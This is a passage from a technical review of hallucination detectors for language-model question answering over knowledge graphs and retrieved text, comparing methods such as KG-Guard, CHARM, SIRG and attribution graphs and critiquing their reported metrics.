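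Making the training sets the same size also removes the main advantage of gold answers, which is that they provide far more data. The full CWQ training set contains 456,141 labelled entities, about 14 times as many as the comparison used. Training on all of them might narrow the gap further.

### Sending flagged answers back to the model

Sawczyn and colleagues also used KG-Guard to correct answers. When it flags an entity, Llama-4-Scout receives the question and subgraph again, along with its last response and the names of the flagged entities, and revises its answer. The loop stops when KG-Guard flags nothing or after five rounds.

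| Benchmark | F1 before | F1 after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 59.5 | 72.5 | 42.8 | 60.4 |
| CWQ | 57.2 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 68.8 |
| PUGG | 53.1 | 67.2 | 45.3 | 62.3 |

F1, which here measures how well the returned entities match the gold set, rises by 13.0 to 14.5 points. Most of the gain comes in the first round, so one round may be enough in practice.

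Part of the improvement probably comes from withdrawing wrong answers rather than finding right ones. On CWQ, the final answers match the gold set exactly for 68.8 percent of questions. But the subgraph contains a gold answer for only about 57 percent of the questions that the model initially answered, so a system limited to entities in the subgraph can't reach 68.8 percent by finding the right ones. The most likely explanation is that the scoring counts "unknown" as a match when the subgraph contains no gold answer.

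If the directed_by triple is missing, replacing "Tom Vale" with "unknown" is still an improvement, but it doesn't give the user the director's name. A second search of the graph might find it.

The experiment also lacks a control in which the model answers a second time without KG-Guard's flags, or with flags on random entities, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the detector and how much from asking again.

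### Explicit checks and triples taken from the answer

A more transparent approach is to test each answer against conditions stated in the question. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (Kitzelmann, 2026) does this without training a detector. For "Who directed Harbour Lights?", the answer should be a person, and a directed_by triple should link the film to that person. The year 2001 fails the first condition. Tom Vale is a person, but no directed_by triple links the film to him.

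Because real graphs are incomplete, the method treats that missing triple as "unknown" and doesn't reject Vale. It gives him a support score of 0.5, since he meets one of two conditions, while Ana Ruiz gets 1.0. The method can reject answers more firmly when a condition excludes something. For questions about drugs that treat a disease but don't cause a certain side effect, filtering raised precision from 0.17 to 0.62. Without the side-effect condition, precision rose only from 0.66 to 0.70. Kitzelmann simulated the candidate answers and deliberately included some that violated the conditions, so the gains with a real language model could be quite different.

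The graph can also help choose between candidate answers. In *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026) collect the shortest paths from the question's entities to each candidate and train a model to rank the candidates. Unlike path reliance in GGA, this doesn't require the gold answer, because each path leads to a candidate.

In *GraphEval*, Sansford, Richardson and colleagues work in the opposite direction, turning the model's output into a graph and checking it against a text. A language model breaks the output into triples, and an entailment model checks each one against the source. If any triple fails, the method flags the whole output.

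On three sets of news summaries, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries) by an average of 6.2 points compared with checking each summary as a whole. For the shortest summaries, which averaged 18 words, the change was between −0.3 and +1.3 points. Answers from a knowledge graph are usually even shorter. An answer such as "Tom Vale" contains no triple until software combines it with the question, so splitting the answer into triples helps little here.

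## When internal signals fail or do not transfer

A detector can use internal signals only if the model's internal processing differs between right and wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is true of some hallucinations but not others. Other studies find that the same signal can behave differently in different models, though methods that trace information through the network in more detail give somewhat better results.

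### Recall is not truth

Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago in models' training text. That association helps a model answer where he lived, but it can also lead the model to answer that he was born there. Cheang and colleagues call such an error an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination has little connection to the subject of the question. A model that has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston may still name Portland as her birthplace.

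To separate associated errors from unassociated ones, the team turned 12,293 Wikidata triples into fill-in-the-blank questions for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much its next-token probabilities shifted. They labelled the error associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

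They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time, with 1,000 answers of each class for training and 200 for testing. The table gives the AUC.

| What the detector uses | Llama-3, associated | Llama-3, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
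| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Unassociated errors are easy to detect and associated ones are hard. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true.

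The number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page detects Llama-3's unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.87, without using any information from inside the model. This makes the other detectors' high scores less impressive, because much of what they pick up may be how well known the subject is. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94 percent of answers were unassociated errors and 1 percent were associated errors. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 34 percent and 14 percent, so associated errors made up nearly a third of all mistakes about famous subjects.

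Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the labelling rule selects errors that depend heavily on the subject's name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this explains some of the similarity in attention. As independent support, they report that corrupting the hidden states of the subject's name also has a large effect on both groups. But those hidden states can affect the answer only through attention, so this is largely the same test.

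Hidden states still contain some information about truth. Their AUC of 0.69 is well above chance, while answer probability reached only 0.49 on the same errors. But 0.69 is too low for a detector that has to work without a second check.

A further experiment supports this. The team fine-tuned Llama-3 to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers to others. On new questions, it refused 82 percent of those with unassociated errors but only 28 percent of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 percent it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it to refuse questions with associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33 percent.

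### When a triple contradicts a strong association

Cheang and colleagues did not put retrieved facts in the prompt, so their results apply to knowledge graphs only by inference. If the training text strongly associates Tom Vale with Harbour Lights, a model asked who directed it might ignore the triple (Harbour Lights, directed_by, Ana Ruiz) in its prompt and answer "Tom Vale" from memory.

Detecting when a model recalls an answer from memory might be more useful in question answering over knowledge graphs than in the original study. In that study, both correct and wrong answers came from memory, so detecting recall could not separate them. When the prompt contains triples, the model can read the right answer from them, so recall is a reason to suspect the answer is wrong. ReDeEP's score for parametric knowledge relies on much the same idea.

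However, a model that has learned a lot about a famous film may remember its director as well as its actors. It might then produce "Ana Ruiz" from memory even though the triple is in the prompt, and a recall detector would raise a false alarm. The detector would also miss an error if the model read "Tom Vale" off the starred_actor triple, because that answer would come from the prompt and not from memory. Both problems could be common in WebQSP, since its search queries probably concern mostly well-known subjects.

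GGA could do particularly badly when the model answers "Tom Vale" from memory. The model has then paid little attention to the directed_by triple, so path reliance (PRD) is low. Semantic alignment (SAS) is probably high, because Vale's name appears in the starred_actor triple. In Li and colleagues' data, answers with low PRD and high SAS were hallucinated least often, so the detector would tend to accept this answer.

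Researchers could test this by changing the answer in some triples, for both famous and obscure subjects, and seeing which answers the model gives. Blocking attention to the changed triple would then help show where each answer came from. If the model's probabilities barely change, the answer probably came from memory.

### The same features on different models

A signal can also depend on which model wrote the answer. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested this on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which has 5,767 responses from six models. Like SAS, its features depend on similarity between the answer and the evidence, but they are not internal signals because they come from a separate text encoder.

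For each response, Shen builds a small graph whose nodes are the question, the retrieved passages and the sentences of the answer. A passage is linked to the question, an answer sentence or another passage if their cosine similarity is at least 0.4. Three measures then describe how well the evidence supports the answer:

- **coverage**, the share of answer sentences linked to at least one passage
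- **support**, the average share of passages linked to each answer sentence
- **connectivity**, the share of answer sentences that a chain of links connects to the question.

The overall score is

(coverage + support + connectivity − isolation) / 3

where isolation is the share of answer sentences with no links, which always equals 1 minus coverage. A high score should mean that the answer is well supported. The table shows the average score of truthful answers minus that of hallucinated ones, and the AUC of a classifier trained on the three measures, isolation and the similarity between passages.

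| Answering model | Share hallucinated | Difference in score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | +0.016 | 0.493 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | +0.029 | 0.536 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | +0.007 | 0.528 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | −0.010 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.008 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.038 | 0.456 |

For the Llama-2 models, truthful answers score slightly higher than hallucinated ones, as expected, but the reverse is true for the other three models. Shen suggests that stronger models hallucinate in wording close to that of the passages. In one case, GPT-4 added an unsupported step to instructions for cleaning under a laptop keyboard, and the answer still got the maximum score of 1.

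The explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for a reversal is weak. The test set has 146 GPT-4 answers and 141 GPT-3.5 answers, of which only about 6 and 11, respectively, would be hallucinated at the overall hallucination rates. Even with so few, chance is unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's AUC of 0.244, but the GPT-4 result could easily be noise. The reversal also depends on the similarity threshold. At 0.3, Llama-2-70B shows it too, and at 0.6 or above, none of the six models does.

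Shen also reports that reversing the scores for the GPT models and Mistral raises the AUC for all the answers together from 0.556 to 0.669, and takes this as a sign that the features are informative. But within each of the two groups of models, the AUC is close to 0.5 whether or not the scores are reversed. The gain must come from comparing answers across the groups, which differ greatly in how often they hallucinate. By the reported rates, labeling every Llama-2 answer hallucinated and every other answer truthful would give an AUC of about 0.64. ReDeEP's combined score on RAGTruth had the same problem, with tasks instead of models.

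The study shows that these features are nearly useless on most of the models, including all three Llama-2 models. The evidence across models is more limited for internal signals on knowledge graphs. PRD was weak on Llama-2-7B and barely better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B, while SAS did about equally well on both. Sawczyn and colleagues retrained even KG-Guard, which uses no internal signals, for every answering model.

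### Tracing how information flows

An attention weight shows how much of a token's information a head takes in, but not how much that information affects the answer, as the attention sink on the first token illustrates. Two recent methods try to measure tokens' contributions directly, and a third keeps the attention between individual tokens instead of averaging it. All three were tested on text, not on triples.

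#### Attribution graphs

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, estimate how much each token contributes to the answer, both directly and through other tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Replace each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer using units of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Fix the attention weights at the values they had when the model produced the answer. The effects of the units on one another then simply add up.
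3. Divide the score of the answer token among the units that contributed to it, and trace those contributions back through the layers.
4. Add up the contributions for each pair of tokens. The result is a graph whose links show how strongly one token affected another.

The team applied this to Llama-3-8B on three benchmarks whose questions require facts from several passages: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. For each benchmark, they compared 500 answers that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged correct with 500 it judged wrong. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more links, and depended less on a single central token. Qwen-3-8B showed similar differences, which is modest evidence that the pattern holds across models.

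They then trained a graph neural network to predict from the graph whether an answer was correct, using half of the answers for training and validation and half for testing. On average, its accuracy was 11.53 percent higher than Llama-3's when Llama-3 was asked to judge its own answers. That is a weak baseline, because models often judge their own answers poorly. A classifier trained on hidden states would have been a stronger one. The features may also partly reflect the length of the answer, since the density of a graph depends on how many tokens it contains. Guo and colleagues describe the detector as finding unfaithful answers, but their labels record whether an answer is correct.

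Guo and colleagues examined 667 MuSiQue questions with both useful and distracting passages in the prompt. When the model was wrong, more of the influence flowed from the question to parts of the answer taken from the passages, and less of it stayed within the question. They interpret this as the model picking text that superficially matches the question before working out what the question asks. This resembles reading "Tom Vale" off the starred_actor triple. ReDeEP was designed for the opposite failure, in which the model relies too little on the supplied text. A detector that treats heavy use of the prompt as a good sign could miss the failure Guo and colleagues describe.

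To test this interpretation, the researchers changed the attention weights while the model was answering. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In the later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent. This is better causal evidence than a correlation, but they made the three changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

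The change to attention adds almost no computing time, but the detector needs transcoders for the particular model and a new attribution graph for every answer. Guo and colleagues report no time or memory figures for building the graphs.

#### Reasoning graphs from relevance scores

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace contributions backwards from the answer. Their detector, SIRG, uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's score for an output token and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit computes 2*a* + *b*, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, then *a* contributes 6 of the output of 10, so it gets 60% of the unit's share of the score and *b* gets 40%. Repeating this down to the prompt gives every earlier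 token a score.

SIRG then splits the prompt and the response into fragments, roughly a sentence each, and keeps only the scores of words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs and names. It links each fragment of the response to the earlier fragments that contributed most to it. Hu and colleagues observed that hallucinated fragments depend more on what the model has already written and less on the supplied text. The lookback ratio is based on the same idea.

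SIRG uses the internal scores to select sources for each fragment of the response, not to judge the fragment directly. A small text classifier with 124 million parameters then receives each fragment with its sources and predicts whether the fragment is hallucinated. SIRG flags the whole response if the share of hallucinated fragments exceeds a chosen threshold.

The table compares SIRG's F1 with that of LRP4RAG, an earlier detector that also uses relevance propagation but doesn't group the scores into fragments.

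| Dataset and answering model | SIRG | LRP4RAG |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-7B | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-13B | 81.8 | 75.9 |
| Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Dolly, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 80.8 |

The F1 scores in this comparison may not all describe the same class. Hu and colleagues code truthful responses as 1 and discuss SIRG's recall "for correct samples", which suggests that its F1 measures how well it finds truthful responses. But some baseline scores must describe hallucinated responses. On the Llama-13B data, where 590 of the 989 responses are truthful, one version of SelfCheckGPT has a recall of 89 percent and a precision of 43 percent. If those figures described truthful responses, the precision would be at least 57 percent, even if the detector had also accepted every hallucinated response.

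If SIRG's scores are for identifying truthful responses, its 81.8 on Llama-13B is less impressive, because labeling every response truthful would score about 74.7. AUC would avoid this problem, but Hu and colleagues report only precision, recall and F1.

In a test of whether SIRG's relevance scores reflect what the model uses, hiding the highest-scoring fragments changed the model's output much more than hiding the lowest-scoring ones across 100 samples. The text classifier was not tested with fragments chosen by ordinary text similarity, so it is unclear whether it would do as well with them. That comparison matters because SIRG worked best when the classifier received 15 source fragments, which may be a large part of a short prompt.

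The small classifier needs little computing time, but relevance propagation requires a backward pass through the answering model for every token it generates. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computing time, but don't measure it.

For knowledge graphs, each triple could serve as a fragment. If the model answers "Tom Vale", SIRG might select the starred_actor triple as the main source, and a classifier that also received the question could detect that the relation is wrong, which neither PRD nor SAS can do. Testing this would be a natural experiment, especially since short triples make the evidence easy to separate.

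#### Attention between individual tokens

CHARM (Frasca et al., ICLR 2026) keeps the attention between each pair of tokens separate for every layer and head, so its graph neural network can learn which heads matter and how attention passes through intermediate tokens. Frasca and colleagues prove that one round of message passing can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired, as long as prompts and responses have a maximum length.

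On news summaries by Llama-2-7B, CHARM's AUC was 0.754 with the attention links and 0.708 without them. On arithmetic problems answered by Mistral-7B, the difference was much smaller (0.817 with the links and 0.806 without). The structure of attention therefore seems to help most when the model has to use a supplied text, as it does in knowledge graph question answering.

CHARM's advantage shrinks on a new dataset. The table gives the AUC for detectors trained on one task and tested on the other.

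| Detector | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.686 | 0.620 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| CHARM | 0.641 | 0.655 |

CHARM scored about 0.1 lower when it was trained on one task and tested on the other than when it was trained and tested on the same task, and this held in both directions. No detector was best in both directions. LUCID's good results on benchmarks it was not trained on are more encouraging, but those benchmarks all consist of questions about knowledge graphs, so the change is smaller than from questions to summaries.

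Frasca and colleagues split the data more strictly than Chuang and colleagues did for the lookback ratio. The original random split could put parts of the same response in both the training and test data, which can make a detector look better than it is. For the same reason, when a detector is trained on several answers to one graph question, those answers should all go in the same split.

CHARM is the only one of the three with detailed time and memory figures. Ignoring attention weights of 0.05 or less reduced its average memory use on the question dataset from 1,177 megabytes, when it kept nearly all links, to 104 megabytes, with no loss of accuracy. It takes about a millisecond per response. On film questions, it took about a tenth of a millisecond, while semantic entropy took 5.9 seconds because the model had to write ten more answers. CHARM's figures seem to cover only the detector,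 and recording the attention weights takes additional time and memory.

### Limits in practice

Detectors that need internal signals don't work directly on models available only as an online service, which is why Cheang and colleagues studied only open models. One workaround, used by Volodichev and colleagues, is to give the prompt and the finished answer to a small open model and record that model's signals instead. But those signals show how the small model processes the answer, not how the original model produced it. If the original model recalled "Tom Vale" from training, the small model's signals may not show this, because it may not have learned the same information.

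Results for GGA and LUCID may also not carry over to larger models, which hallucinate less often and perhaps in different ways. The internal signals for both came only from Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, models of about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. Zhu and colleagues also had a 235-billion-parameter model answer the questions, but they did not record its internal signals.

LUCID also cannot be moved directly from one model to another. Its 784 numbers per entity correspond to the attention heads of Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so the same method would produce 5,120 numbers. Even when two models have the same number of heads, a head in one has no natural counterpart in the other. Each new model therefore needs a new detector and new labelled answers, and a larger model may need more labels because the detector has more features to learn from. GGA's signals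 are single numbers that can be computed for any open model, but the threshold that indicates a hallucination may still differ between models.

Better access and larger models would not solve the problem of errors in the graph, because an answer that repeats a false triple is still faithful to the graph. Even if the training labels mark such answers as hallucinated, as LUCID's human annotators would, the detector may be unable to learn to recognize them from attention weights.

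Internal signals can also miss errors caused by missing triples. Suppose Ana Ruiz directed four films and the graph lists three. A model that counts the triples correctly will answer that she directed three. This answer is wrong, but it is faithful to the graph, and the model's internal signals should look like those for a correct answer. Finding the fourth film requires another source.
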